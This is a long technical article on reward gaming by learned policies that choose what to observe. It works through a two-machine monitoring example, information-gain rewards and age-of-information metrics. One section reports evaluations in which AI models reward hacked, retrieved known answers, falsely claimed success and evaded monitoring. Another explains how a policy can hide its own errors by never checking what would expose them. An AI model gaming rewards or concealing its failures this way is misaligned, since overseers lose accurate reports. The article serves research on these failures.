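# Reward gaming by learned policies that choose what to observe

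## What it means to choose observations and to game the reward for them

Many artificial systems cannot observe everything they need at once, so they have to choose what to observe. A monitoring network polls one sensor at a time, a diagnostic assistant picks the next question for a patient, a research agent opens only some web pages, and a vision model enlarges one part of an image. Each system has to find out a *true state*, the facts about the world that its observations should track, and uses a *sensing policy*, a learned rule that selects what it observes next.

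Engineers often train sensing policies by reinforcement learning, in which the system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that earned more. The designer's *true objective* is usually an accurate estimate of the true state or a good decision based on that estimate. Scoring this directly requires knowing the true state, and a designer who always knew it would have little need for the policy. Training therefore often uses a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that stands in for the true objective, such as how fresh the data are, how many searches the agent ran or how far its uncertainty fell. A policy can earn a high proxy reward without making the estimate more accurate, and can even make it less accurate.

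Planning theorists, sensor-network engineers and people who train language models have each encountered versions of this problem, often under different names.

### Two machines and one check per step

In a small example, two machines, A and B, are each either "up" or "down". At every step, machine A changes state with probability 0.01 and machine B with probability 0.30, independently of each other. A monitor then checks one machine, which reveals that machine's state without error. For each machine, the monitor reports the most probable state given its last reading. The true objective is to minimize total error, the number of wrong estimates across both machines over time. The sensing policy decides only which machine to check at each step.

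The standard formalism for such problems is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and "partially observable" means that the agent sees only evidence about the state. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes a POMDP by six components.

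| Component | Meaning | In the two-machine example |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | four: both up, both down, and the two mixed cases |
| 𝒜 | the actions | check A; check B |
| T(s, a, s′) | the probability that the world moves from s to s′ after action a | fixed by the rates 0.01 and 0.30, whichever machine the monitor checks |
| Ω | the possible observations | "up"; "down" |
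| O(s′, a, o) | the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′ | 1 if o is the checked machine's real state, otherwise 0 |
| R(s, a) | the expected immediate reward | minus the number of wrong estimates |

The last row works only if the estimate counts as part of the action, since otherwise R could not depend on it. *Apple* (2025), a paper on learned active perception, also defines the action this way. Its agent outputs a control signal, such as a finger movement, together with its current estimate of the property it is trying to learn.

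Because the agent cannot see s, it needs a memory of what it has seen. Kaelbling and colleagues split the agent into a state estimator, which keeps the memory up to date, and a policy, which acts on it. The memory takes the form of a *belief*, a probability distribution b over the possible true states. After action a and observation o, the new belief in a state s′ is

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b).

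The sum updates the old belief to account for how the world may have changed. The factor O then weights each candidate state by how likely the observation is in that state, and the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot on four squares in a row. The third square is a goal that the robot can recognise, and the other three look alike. The robot starts with equal probability on each of those three squares and tries to move east, but it goes the wrong way one time in ten. If it then doesn't see the goal, it should change its belief to probability 0.10 for the first square and 0.45 each for the second and fourth.

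The two machines have a simpler update. If a machine changes state with probability p per step, the chance that it is still in the state shown by a reading k steps old is ½[1 + (1 − 2p)ᵏ]. For machine A this is 0.99 after one step and about 0.91 after ten. For machine B it is 0.70 after one step, 0.58 after two, and about one half after five. The chance never drops below one half, so the most probable state is always the last reading, however old. Two steps after a reading of "up" on each machine, the monitor reports "up" for both, though the report is correct with probability 0.98 for A and only 0.58 for B. Kaelbling and colleagues reject the most probable state as a sufficient memory because an agent has to know how unsure it is to know when to look again.

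A general POMDP does not separate acting on the world from gathering information about it, since most actions do some of both. The two machines belong to a narrower class. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception* (Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that may use K of its N sensors at each step, and uses data from a multi-camera tracking system in a shopping mall. Choosing a camera does not change what the shoppers do. Reducing uncertainty is an end in itself here, because somebody else, such as a human guard, makes the decision that uses the information.

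The reward is awkward to write down because the agent has no preference for one state over another, so long as it knows which one holds. Satsangi and colleagues compare two solutions. The first rewards the agent for a belief with low entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. This is close to rewarding information gain, the expected drop in uncertainty from one observation. In the second, the agent names the true state and receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They prove that a problem written in either form can be converted into the other, provided that the belief reward is a maximum of linear functions (entropy itself must be approximated). But their agents update beliefs by Bayes' rule from a known model of the world. A learned system may have neither the model nor the rule, and then it matters that the system can compute the entropy of its own belief without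 anyone knowing the truth, whereas a reward for correct answers requires somebody to have the answers, at least during training.

### What counts as gaming

*Reward gaming*, which much of the literature calls reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward while the true objective gets worse. In 2022 Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average under the proxy, and J₂(π) for the same under the true reward. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are two policies π and π′ with

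J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a household robot whose owner wants the attic, bedroom and kitchen clean and values each room at 1. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it scores cleaning the attic alone (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (0 points), while the owner would score them 1 and 2. The pair of rewards is therefore hackable. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though it omits the kitchen. An incomplete proxy is therefore not always hackable, but unhackability is a very demanding condition. Once policies may act at random, only a constant proxy or one that orders all policies exactly as the true reward does can satisfy it.

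Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider this too restrictive to be of much use, and define hacking relative to a base policy instead. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward in the situations the base policy encounters. Hacking occurs if optimising that proxy produces a lower true reward than the base policy did. In their traffic simulation, the true reward is short total commuting time and the proxy is average vehicle speed. The two correlate under ordinary driving, but optimising a policy for speed breaks the correlation and makes commutes longer than they were. Requiring correlation under the base policy rules out absurd proxies, such as a reward for the opposite of the goal, which nobody would describe as being hacked. The base policy also sets the level of true reward below which a result counts as bad.

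Reward gaming is common in current AI systems, at least where testers have looked for it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a September review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects recent counts. The evaluation organisation METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode test. Cursor, which makes a code editor, had an auditor model review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming benchmark, and the auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known answer. In transcripts of real coding sessions, the research group Transluce looked for false claims of success and evasion of monitoring, and rated nearly 2% as severe. The studies that Rogero compares give conflicting evidence on whether more capable models do this more often. The gap between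 80% and 2% reflects the tasks as well as the models, because people build hard tests partly to provoke this behaviour and ordinary users aren't trying to.

### Why a sensing policy hides its own errors

Reviewers could make those counts because they had the full transcript and knew what an honest solution would look like. Older examples are even easier to spot. Skalse and colleagues mention a boat in a racing game that, as anyone watching the screen could see, went in circles collecting power-ups instead of racing.

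Supervisors have less to go on with a sensing policy because it also chooses the evidence by which they usually judge it. Suppose a policy checks only machine A. At each check, the operators compare the new reading with the estimate carried over from the previous step, and the two agree 99 times in 100. The log contains no errors for machine B because the policy never checks it, even though the monitor's estimate for B has long been no better than chance. Nobody has falsified anything, and the accuracy figure is correct for machine A, but the policy chose which machine the figure covers.

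Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, traced this to a general cause they called partially observed goals. Their example is an office-cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes and "might simply close its eyes". The robot's task is to get the office clean, but it can confirm this only through imperfect perception, so the designer ends up rewarding what the robot perceives. Amodei and colleagues note that a correct reward written in terms of actions and observations always exists in principle, but it often involves such long and tangled dependencies that nobody can use it in practice.

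A policy can game its reward crudely by not observing at all. It may also keep observing but do so too often where observing earns more reward. The system's own confidence is a poor check on this because it is computed from the same selected readings, using a belief update that may itself be faulty.

### Three findings that look alike

Studies in this area establish quite different things, and readers can easily take one for another.

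Some show a *mismatch on paper*. A proof or a calculation gives two policies that the proxy and the true objective rank in opposite orders, which is Skalse and colleagues' condition for a hackable pair. This needs no training run, so it leaves open whether any learning algorithm would arrive at the worse policy. Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definitions conservative.

Other results show *learned gaming*, where researchers trained a policy, measured both scores, and found that the proxy had risen and the true objective had fallen. Every such result contains a mismatch on paper, since the policies before and after training are the required pair, but a mismatch on paper does not always lead to learned gaming. Skalse and colleagues cite an experimental study by Pan and colleagues, who built proxy rewards by hand for a range of environments and found that optimising them led to reward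 hacking in five of nine settings. In some published training curves, both scores rise together for a while before the true reward collapses and the proxy keeps rising. A study that stops early, or that plots only the proxy, therefore cannot establish learned gaming or rule it out.

The remaining possibility is a *failure to gather*, in which the reward is sound but the policy still never learns to seek information. In *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to question a simulated patient or user, with a reward that scored only the final answer and ignored how the agent gathered its evidence. The reward rose during training while the informativeness of the questions levelled off or fell. They explain that a good question improves the final answer only if the agent uses the reply properly.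 An agent that handles replies badly therefore gets little signal that its question was good, and an agent that asks poor questions gets few useful replies to practise on. Because the fault here lies in how credit is assigned, redesigning the reward, which is the natural response to learned gaming, would be misdirected. Their proposed remedy keeps the outcome reward and shifts credit among the steps within an episode.

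Whether a policy has learned to game its reward or has only failed to gather information depends on what the designer wanted. If the true objective is a correct diagnosis, the agents of Zou and colleagues improved and did not game their reward. If it is a diagnosis that rests on what the patient said, the agents got worse even as their proxy reward rose. When the experimenters replaced every patient reply with "Unknown", they found that training had made accuracy less dependent on the replies. Anyone who claims reward gaming therefore needs to state the true objective first, and narrowly enough to measure.

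### Choosing what to read is not tampering with the sensor

In all three findings, the instruments work properly. In *reward tampering*, by contrast, the agent corrupts the process that produces the reward, for instance by interfering with a sensor or with the memory that stores the score. Amodei and colleagues list it separately from partially observed goals and give the example of a game-playing agent that alters the sensor counting its points. Others use the terms more loosely. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and find the boundary somewhat imprecise, since a reward function could in principle penalise tampering like any other act. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists reward gaming, specification gaming and reward tampering as synonyms or closely related terms, and puts rewritten tests and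 tricks with camera angles in the same class.

For sensing policies, it is useful to distinguish tampering with a sensor from choosing not to check it, because the two faults require different inspections. If an agent rewires machine B's sensor to always show "up", a technician who tests the sensor will discover the tampering. The same test will find nothing wrong if a policy never checks machine B, because the sensor still works.

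## Mathematical results on what a reward for information pays for

A policy can choose its observations badly even if every sensor works and every belief update follows Bayes' rule. This can happen when the policy is rewarded for information, because rewarding how much uncertainty each observation removes can favour very different policies from rewarding how little uncertainty remains.

### Entropy and two rewards built on it

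The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. For a belief b over possible states s, it is

H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s),

measured in bits. A belief that puts all its probability on one state has an entropy of 0, and a belief split evenly between two states has an entropy of 1. One step after a reading, the probabilities for machine B are 0.70 and 0.30, which gives 0.88 bits. For machine A they are 0.99 and 0.01, which gives 0.08 bits. The machines are independent, so their entropies add.

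Lauri, Atanasov and colleagues (2016), in *Myopic Policy Bounds for Information Acquisition POMDPs*, a paper on robots that gather information, define information gain within the two-stage belief update. The world's movement first turns the belief b into a predicted belief bᵃ, and the observation then turns that into b′. The information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty during the second stage alone:

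I(b, a) = H(bᵃ) − E[H(b′)],

where E averages over the observations that the agent might receive. The definition also allows other measures of uncertainty in place of H, provided that they are non-negative and concave. Concavity guarantees that the gain is never negative. A single surprising observation can leave the agent less certain than before, but observations can't do so on average.

The alternative is a *negative-uncertainty reward*, −H(b′), which depends only on the agent's uncertainty after the observation.

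### Adding up the gains over time

Write Uₜ for the expected uncertainty after the observation at step t, and Mₜ for the uncertainty that the world's movement adds just before that observation. The agent approaches the observation with uncertainty Uₜ₋₁ + Mₜ and comes away with Uₜ, so its expected gain is

Gₜ = Uₜ₋₁ + Mₜ − Uₜ.

Over n steps, every U between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel and leave

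G₁ + … + Gₙ = U₀ − Uₙ + (M₁ + … + Mₙ).

The difference U₀ − Uₙ is the lasting reduction in uncertainty and can never exceed U₀, but the sum in brackets has no such limit. Over a long run, almost all of the reward therefore comes from removing uncertainty that entered during the run, and a policy earns the most by letting in as much as possible. It can do this by watching whatever changes fastest or by acting to make the world harder to predict.

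The table illustrates the effect for the two machines, giving long-run averages per step under three schedules. Remaining uncertainty and wrong estimates are counted across both machines just after each check.

| Schedule | Information gain (bits) | Remaining uncertainty (bits) | Wrong estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always check B | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| Check B nine times in ten, A once | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.073 |
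| Alternate between A and B | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.155 |

Under the first schedule, B's entropy rises to 0.88 bits between checks and returns to zero at each check. Machine A's entropy stays at a full bit because nobody checks it. Under the second schedule, each ten-step cycle contains eight checks of B that yield 0.88 bits each, one that yields 0.98 because B has gone unchecked for two steps, and one check of A that yields 0.44. The total is 8.47 bits, or 0.85 per step. After the checks, entropy averages 0.24 bits for A and 0.09 for B over the cycle. Alternating between the machines earns 0.14 bits from each check of A and 0.98 from each check of B, and leaves 0.08 bits of uncertainty on one step and 0.88 on the next.

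Information gain ranks the worst schedule first and the best one second. Negative uncertainty ranks all three schedules in the same order as the count of wrong estimates does. Always checking A would leave the same 1.00 bits of uncertainty and the same 0.500 wrong estimates as always checking B, but would earn only 0.08 bits per step, about a tenth as much.

This mismatch is calculated by comparing hand-picked schedules, and a learner that maximised information gain would not check only B. Once A has gone unread for long enough, checking it yields nearly a full bit, which is more than checking B again would. Among schedules that check A at regular intervals and B the rest of the time, the one with the highest gain checks A about once in sixty steps. It yields 0.884 bits and about 0.21 wrong estimates per step, roughly three times as many wrong estimates as the schedule that checks A once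 in ten steps. Minimising remaining uncertainty leads to checking A every sixth step, which gives 0.074 wrong estimates per step. The minimum for such schedules is 0.071, reached by checking A every eighth step, so negative uncertainty is a close but imperfect proxy for accuracy here.

Much depends on where the measurement of gain begins. Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, measure it from the belief held before the world moves, as H(b) − E[H(b′)]. The M terms then drop out, and the undiscounted total is just U₀ − Uₙ. If the designer also applies a discount factor γ below 1, so that later rewards count for less, the total over an unlimited run becomes

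U₀ − (1 − γ)(U₁ + γU₂ + γ²U₃ + …).

This reward equals the discounted negative-uncertainty reward up to a constant and a positive scale factor, so both rank all policies in the same way. Two papers can therefore both use the term "maximising information gain" for training rewards that favour different policies. Anyone checking such a reward has to find out whether the starting uncertainty is measured before or after the world's state changes.

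When a patient has one fixed disease and the questions do not alter it, every M is zero and the total information gain equals the total fall in uncertainty, so it makes no difference which one is rewarded. The objection to information gain applies when the true state changes or the agent's actions disturb it.

### Uncertainty that the agent creates

Neither machine changes state because the monitor looks at it. A moving robot, however, can add to its own uncertainty, and Lauri and colleagues use this case to argue for negative uncertainty as the reward. Their robot has to work out its own position and starts with u bits of uncertainty. Moving fast raises this to u + m bits, while moving slowly raises it to u + h bits, where h is smaller than m. In both cases a sensor reading then removes k bits, leaving u + m − k bits after the fast motion and u + h − k bits after the slow one. The negative-uncertainty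 reward is therefore higher for the slow motion, as it should be. The paper then gives the information gains as m − k for the fast motion and h − k for the slow one, and concludes that information gain favours the fast, risky motion.

That conclusion does not follow from the paper's definition of information gain, which is the predicted uncertainty minus the uncertainty after the reading. For the fast motion this is (u + m) − (u + m − k) = k, and the same subtraction gives k for the slow motion. The printed quantity, m − k, is the net rise in entropy over the whole step, which the robot should keep small. Because information gain is equal for the two motions, the reward does not discourage the one that leaves the robot more uncertain. This is a defect, but a less serious one than the paper claims.

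Information gain favours the risky, fast motion outright only if the reading after it removes more uncertainty than the reading after the slow one. Suppose that after moving fast the robot could be on any of 32 equally likely squares (5 bits of uncertainty), and the reading narrows these to 4 (2 bits). After moving slowly it could be on any of 8 equally likely squares (3 bits), and the reading narrows these to 2 (1 bit). The gain is 3 bits for moving fast and 2 bits for moving slowly, so information gain favours moving fast, although this leaves the robot with twice as many possible positions. Negative uncertainty favours moving slowly. Such differences are common, because a reading can rule out more possibilities when more are open.

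Lauri and colleagues use negative uncertainty for the rest of their paper, adding it with a weight to any ordinary task reward. Their reason, which still holds after the example is corrected, is that the two rewards differ when the choice of action strongly affects how uncertain the agent is before it observes anything.

### Rewarding correct predictions

In their new paper, Satsangi and colleagues note that a negative-entropy reward requires the true probabilities of the POMDP, which a system trained from data does not have. They replace it with a *prediction reward*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The shopping-mall study analysed the same reward for agents with a known model of the world. An agent that names the most probable value of its target quantity has an expected reward of maxᵢ b(i), the largest probability in its belief. Satsangi and colleagues work out how far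 this expected reward is from negative entropy.

The geometry is easiest to see for a target with two possible values. Plotted against the probability of one value, negative entropy is a U-shaped curve that is highest at the two ends, where the agent is certain, and lowest at even odds. The expected prediction reward is a V over the same range. If it is shifted down by a suitable constant, each arm of the V touches the curve at one point and lies below it everywhere else. For a target with N possible values, and with natural logarithms, the gap between them is

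−H(b) − maxᵢ b(i) + log(e + N − 1).

The gap always lies between 0 and log(e + N − 1) − 1. With two values, it is zero when the more probable one has probability of about 0.73, and it rises to 0.12 at even odds and 0.31 at certainty. With a hundred values, the upper limit is about 3.6, while entropy ranges only from 0 to 4.6. The guarantee is therefore fairly weak for targets with many values.

A gap of this kind can reverse a ranking. Suppose one line of questioning leaves a doctor with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for three diseases, and another leaves 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The first line has the higher prediction reward because its best single guess is right more often. The second has the higher negative entropy because it leaves 1.00 bits of uncertainty rather than 1.37. The first line is better if the doctor must immediately choose one disease to treat, but the second may be better if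 a further test can separate the two remaining diseases. For the two machines, the true objective is the number of correct estimates, and rewarding that directly would lead to checking A every eighth step instead of every sixth.

Satsangi and colleagues apply the idea in a method which they call deep anticipatory networks. One neural network learns from labelled examples to predict the target from the observations, and another learns to choose observations that help the first. The researchers used this to select cameras for tracking people in the mall and to choose which parts of a small image to inspect before classifying it. On the images, a reward throughout the episode worked better than a reward only at the end.

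### How each remedy fails

Negative uncertainty stops being a good proxy if the belief is learned and overconfident. Suppose a learned estimator handles machine A correctly but ignores the age of information for machine B, which is the time since B's newest reading. Whenever B goes unchecked, the estimator assigns a probability of 0.999 to B's last known state, so B appears to contribute only 0.01 bits of uncertainty however long ago the policy checked it. The total uncertainty computed from the estimator's probabilities is 0.01 bits if the policy always checks A, 0.05 if it alternates, and 0.24 if it checks A once in ten steps. The wrong estimates for the same schedules are 0.500, 0.155 and 0.073. The reward therefore ranks these schedules in the reverse order of their accuracy, and a policy that follows it will stop collecting the readings of B that could have exposed the mistake.

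The problem is worse if the same reward also trains the estimator. A belief that always puts all its probability on one state has zero entropy, so the system could earn the maximum reward without observing anything.

A designer who has the true states during training can score the belief against them. One standard penalty is −log₂ of the probability that the estimator gave to the true state. The average penalty equals the entropy if the estimator's probabilities are right and is higher otherwise. In the example, the penalties are about 5.0 bits per step for always checking A, 1.5 for alternating and 0.5 for checking A once in ten, which restores the correct order. This requires somebody to record B's true state at steps when the policy did not check it.

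A prediction reward has a different weakness, because it works only if the policy cannot choose what it predicts. Satsangi and colleagues fix the target in advance (a person's position or the class of an image) and supply its true value during training. Suppose instead that the monitor could choose one machine to report on at each step. It would always be right if it reported on the machine it had just checked. Every schedule could then earn the maximum reward, including one that never checks B.

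The same freedom is harder to spot in a system that learns its own categories. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, analyse agents that choose among several ways of grouping states and score each grouping by how well it predicts its own labels. A coarse grouping may merge two states that call for different actions and still score higher than the correct grouping. An agent that acts on the coarse grouping also generates no data that could refute it. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that such an agent can lose a roughly constant amount of reward in every episode, however many episodes it plays, even though the correct grouping is among its candidates. The result assumes episodes of at least four steps and holds only after an initial run of episodes. An agent that judged every grouping by how well it predicted the same quantity, future reward, would avoid this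 problem.

### How much task reward information seeking costs

That last result comes from work on *regret*, the total reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy. The average loss per episode shrinks to zero if regret grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, but not if it grows linearly. Regret measures lost task reward, so these results apply directly to estimation error only when the task rewards accurate estimates.

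Much of the recent work concerns active inference, a framework from computational neuroscience for modelling agents. An active-inference agent scores each action by the sum of its expected reward and its expected information gain. In the usual treatment of a POMDP, by contrast, the best policy gathers information only when doing so leads to more reward later, so it needs no separate bonus for information.

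Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, examines how a bonus for information affects an agent that has a correct model of the world. With task reward alone, the value of the agent's best policy is a convex function of its belief, so more certain beliefs are generally worth more. Information gain is concave and tends to be larger when the agent is more uncertain, so adding it to the reward can distract the agent from its task. Wei considers negative entropy potentially less distracting because it is convex.

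The same paper also has a result in favour of the bonus. Wei compares an active-inference agent with a naive one that plans as though it would never observe anything again, and derives a smaller upper bound on lost reward for the active-inference agent. This does not prove that the active-inference agent loses less reward. Two of the assumptions are also demanding. Under the best policy, new observations must increase task reward by more than they reduce future information gain, and every action must yield an information gain of at least 2 nats (about 2.9 bits). Checking one machine yields at most 1 bit, so the theorem does not cover the two-machine example.

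Kandemir and Çelikok study agents that must learn how the world works while acting in it, and distinguish information about the current state from information about the rules by which states change. A bonus for information about the state can cause linear regret even when the agent already knows the true rules and rewards. If the agent sees each state exactly, this bonus equals the entropy of its prediction for the next state. In a random world, that entropy never falls to zero, even with unlimited experience. The agent can then keep choosing a worse action because its results are unpredictable, much as the monitor can earn 0.88 bits from machine B at every step. The proof requires a fixed weight on task reward, low enough that the better action's advantage does not outweigh the bonus. Kandemir and Çelikok treat this failure as an instance of the "noisy TV" problem, seen in simulated agents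 that seek out noise.

A bonus for learning the rules has the opposite problem of fading too soon. After an agent has tried an action N times in a given state, the information to be gained from another try shrinks in proportion to 1/N, while the error in its estimate of the action's value shrinks only in proportion to 1/√N. With a hundred times as many tries, the bonus is a hundred times smaller but the error is only ten times smaller. If the agent has underrated the best action by chance, the bonus may soon be too small to make it try that action again, and it then never collects the data that would correct the estimate.

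Kandemir and Çelikok construct an environment with four states, two actions and two steps per episode in which this happens with probability at least 1 in 24, which is enough to make the expected regret linear. The result covers agents that know the rewards, always take the action that currently looks best, and use a bonus weight and prior that do not depend on the number of episodes. This looks more like a failure to gather information than like reward gaming, because the agent stops exploring rather than exploring for the wrong thing.

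Their repair is to take the square root of the information gain and scale it by the range of possible future rewards. The bonus then shrinks at the same rate as the error. If the agent's grouping of states discards nothing relevant, its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. For a task with fixed rewards, this guarantee is no better than the one for agents that only count how often they have tried each action. The repaired bonus has an advantage over Bayes-UCBVI, a leading method, when an adversary picks each new goal after seeing the data that the agent has collected. Such an adversary can exploit the way Bayes-UCBVI tailors its uncertainty estimates to the current goal, but the repaired bonus rewards learning the rules and so does not depend on the goal.

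These proofs need independent checking because they are very new (the preprint dates from October 2026) and because, as Kandemir and Çelikok disclose, AI agents supplied the counterexamples for the lower bounds on regret. Kandemir and Çelikok also report checking the whole work repeatedly themselves.

Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable result for information seeking in *Curiosity is Knowledge*. They prove that a large enough weight on information gain ensures that an active-inference agent's beliefs converge on the truth and its cumulative regret stays bounded, while too large a weight adds unnecessary exploration and regret. According to Kandemir and Çelikok, the guarantee applies to a Gaussian-process bandit, in which the agent repeatedly samples an unknown function to find its maximum, and the weight must exceed a threshold that depends on the problem. The state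 in such a problem doesn't change between samples, so every M in the sum over time is zero, and the agent can't keep earning reward from uncertainty that the world renews.

The right weight is still hard to find because the threshold varies from problem to problem. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) proposes adjusting the weight continuously, raising it when useful information is scarce relative to the task reward at stake and lowering it as the belief approaches a desired level of certainty. The lowering depends on the agent's own belief, so an overconfident estimator would make the agent stop seeking information too early.

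## Sensor-network studies of fresh data and accurate estimates

Rewards based on uncertainty require a belief, and many wireless monitoring systems are too simple to maintain one. Their designers have often used the age of the monitor's newest readings as a simpler measure of how well informed it is.

In a typical network, N sensors share M radio channels, and M is much smaller than N. If the sensors all transmitted whenever they had something to report, many transmissions would collide. A central scheduler therefore polls at most M sensors at each step, while the processes measured by the other sensors keep changing. The two-machine monitor is the smallest such network, with two sensors and one poll per step. Engineers call these systems *pull-based* because the monitor requests each reading. In a *push-based* system, each sensor measures its own process and decides when to transmit. A pull-based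 scheduler has less information, since it must decide whether to request a reading before seeing it.

### Age of information

The *age of information* is the time since the newest received reading was taken,

Δ(t) = t − U(t),

where t is the present time and U(t) is the time stamp of that reading. Age rises by one at every step until a newer reading arrives. Kriouile and Assaad (2022), in *When to pull data from sensors for minimum Age of incorrect Information*, credit Kaul, Yates and Gruteser with introducing the measure in 2012. Engineers adopted it, according to Maatouk, Kriouile and colleagues (2019), in *The Age of Incorrect Information*, because throughput and delay did not capture how current a monitor's information was, and because they expected fresher information to give better real-time estimates. Age is also convenient as a reward, since computing it takes only time stamps and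 no knowledge of the true state.

If the monitor alternates between the two machines, one reading is always new and the other is one step old, so the mean age is 0.5 steps. No schedule can do better, because the unchecked machine's reading is always at least one step old. If the monitor checks B nine times in ten, A's age runs from 0 to 9 steps and averages 4.5, while B's averages 0.1, so the mean age is 2.3 steps.

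The errors follow from the chance that a reading k steps old is now wrong, which for a machine that changes state with probability p is

e(k) = ½[1 − (1 − 2p)ᵏ].

This accounts for the error totals in the earlier comparison of schedules. Alternation keeps the data fresher but produces about twice as many wrong estimates per step as checking B nine times in ten (0.155 compared with 0.073). Almost all of alternation's errors come from B, whose estimate is wrong with probability 0.30 on every second step. Checking B nine times in ten reduces B's share to 0.030, and A contributes the other 0.043.

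Schedules with the same mean age can also differ greatly in accuracy. Checking A nine times in ten and B once gives the same mean age of 2.3 steps but produces nearly six times as many wrong estimates, at 0.418 per step.

This mismatch depends on transmissions being scarce and on the two machines changing at different rates. Maatouk and colleagues prove that, in their model of a single sensor with free transmissions, always sending an update minimises both age and error. If both machines changed at the same rate, alternating between them would minimise error as well as age.

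Similar results hold for other processes. Maatouk and colleagues cite work on estimating a Wiener process (a continuous random walk) over a channel with random delays, where the policy with the lowest squared error is far from the one with the lowest age. They also cite a proof that minimising age is suboptimal for estimating sources that jump between discrete states. Luo and Pappas (2024) give one reason in *On the Cost of Consecutive Estimation Error*. The error for such a source need not rise steadily with age, because the source may return to the state the monitor last saw.

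These mismatches are all theoretical. Whether training a monitor to minimise age would count as reward gaming depends on its starting policy. A monitor that picked a machine at random at every step would have a mean age of 1 and about 0.197 wrong estimates per step. Training it to minimise age would make it alternate between the machines, which would lower both numbers. If the monitor already checked B nine times in ten, the same training would reduce the mean age from 2.3 to 0.5 but double the number of wrong estimates.

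### Counting how long an estimate has been wrong

Maatouk and colleagues object that age keeps rising even while the monitor's estimate is correct. They also object to simply counting errors, because the count treats every wrong step alike. If a monitor believes that an overheating machine is at normal temperature, the damage grows the longer the mistake lasts. Their alternative is the *age of incorrect information*, a time penalty multiplied by an error penalty. In its simplest form it is

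(t − V(t)) × 1{the estimate is wrong},

where V(t) is the last time at which the estimate was right, and the second factor is 1 for a wrong estimate and 0 for a right one. An error that lasts ten steps costs 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55, whereas ten separate errors of one step each cost 10. The penalty returns to zero when the estimate becomes correct, even if no new reading has arrived.

Zanni, Assaad and Soleymani (2026), in *Age of Incorrect Information for Pull-Based State Estimation of General Markov Sources*, derive the expected penalty between readings for a source with any number of states. For one of the two machines, their formula reduces to

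a(k) = e(k) + (1 − p) · a(k − 1), with a(0) = 0.

The term e(k) adds one to the count if the estimate is wrong now. The other term carries over the earlier count if the machine was already in the wrong state and has not changed back. The table shows the formula's results for four schedules. Errors and penalties are totals for both machines, averaged over time and measured just after each check.

| Schedule | Mean age (steps) | Wrong estimates | Age of incorrect information |
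|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between A and B | 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| Check B four times in five, A once | 1.1 | 0.080 | 0.099 |
| Check B nine times in ten, A once | 2.3 | 0.073 | 0.185 |
| Check A nine times in ten, B once | 2.3 | 0.418 | 1.023 |

The new penalty is also lower for alternation than for checking B nine times in ten, although alternation produces twice as many wrong estimates. Machine A rarely changes state, but when it does, a monitor that checks it only every tenth step can stay wrong for a long time. If long errors are worse, as with the overheating machine, this ranking is correct and the error count is the poor proxy. If the designer only wants few wrong estimates, the age of incorrect information is a fairly good proxy. Among schedules that check A at regular intervals and B otherwise, it is lowest when the monitor checks A every fifth step, which gives 0.080 wrong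 estimates per step against a minimum of 0.071.

The size of an error may matter as well as its duration. Kriouile and Assaad consider temperature monitoring, where a large unnoticed change does more harm than a small one. Their distance-based version adds up the gap between the true state and the estimate at each step since they last agreed.

### Estimating the penalty without seeing the truth

In the push-based system of Maatouk and colleagues, the transmitter can compute the penalty exactly because it observes the source and receives acknowledgements showing what the monitor last received. A pull-based scheduler lacks the information to determine whether its estimate is wrong, so it cannot compute the penalty exactly.

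Kriouile and Assaad replace the unknown penalty with its expected value under a model. In their model, each source moves one state further with probability p per step and never turns back, and neighbouring states lie a distance d apart. The expected penalty j steps after a reading is then

d · p · j(j + 1)/2.

The formula no longer contains the true state, only the age j and two parameters that somebody has to supply. If those parameters are wrong, the scheduler minimises the wrong quantity, and the mismatch that the new measure was meant to remove returns.

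Suppose the two-machine monitor has the rates swapped, so that it treats A as the volatile machine. It would then calculate that it should check B only every fifth step, at an expected cost of 0.099 per step. The real cost would be about 0.59, with 0.34 wrong estimates per step, more than twice as many as under simple alternation. This particular mistake would be easy to detect, because each new reading of B would differ from the previous one about half the time, whereas the model predicts about one time in twenty. But a scheduler with fixed parameters doesn't compare its readings with its model or revise the rates.

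With many sensors, computing the best schedule becomes intractable even with the right parameters. The usual shortcut is the *Whittle index*, which assigns a priority to each sensor separately. A sensor's index is the penalty per poll at which polling it and waiting would be equally good, so a sensor more worth polling has a higher index. The scheduler polls the M sensors with the highest indices.

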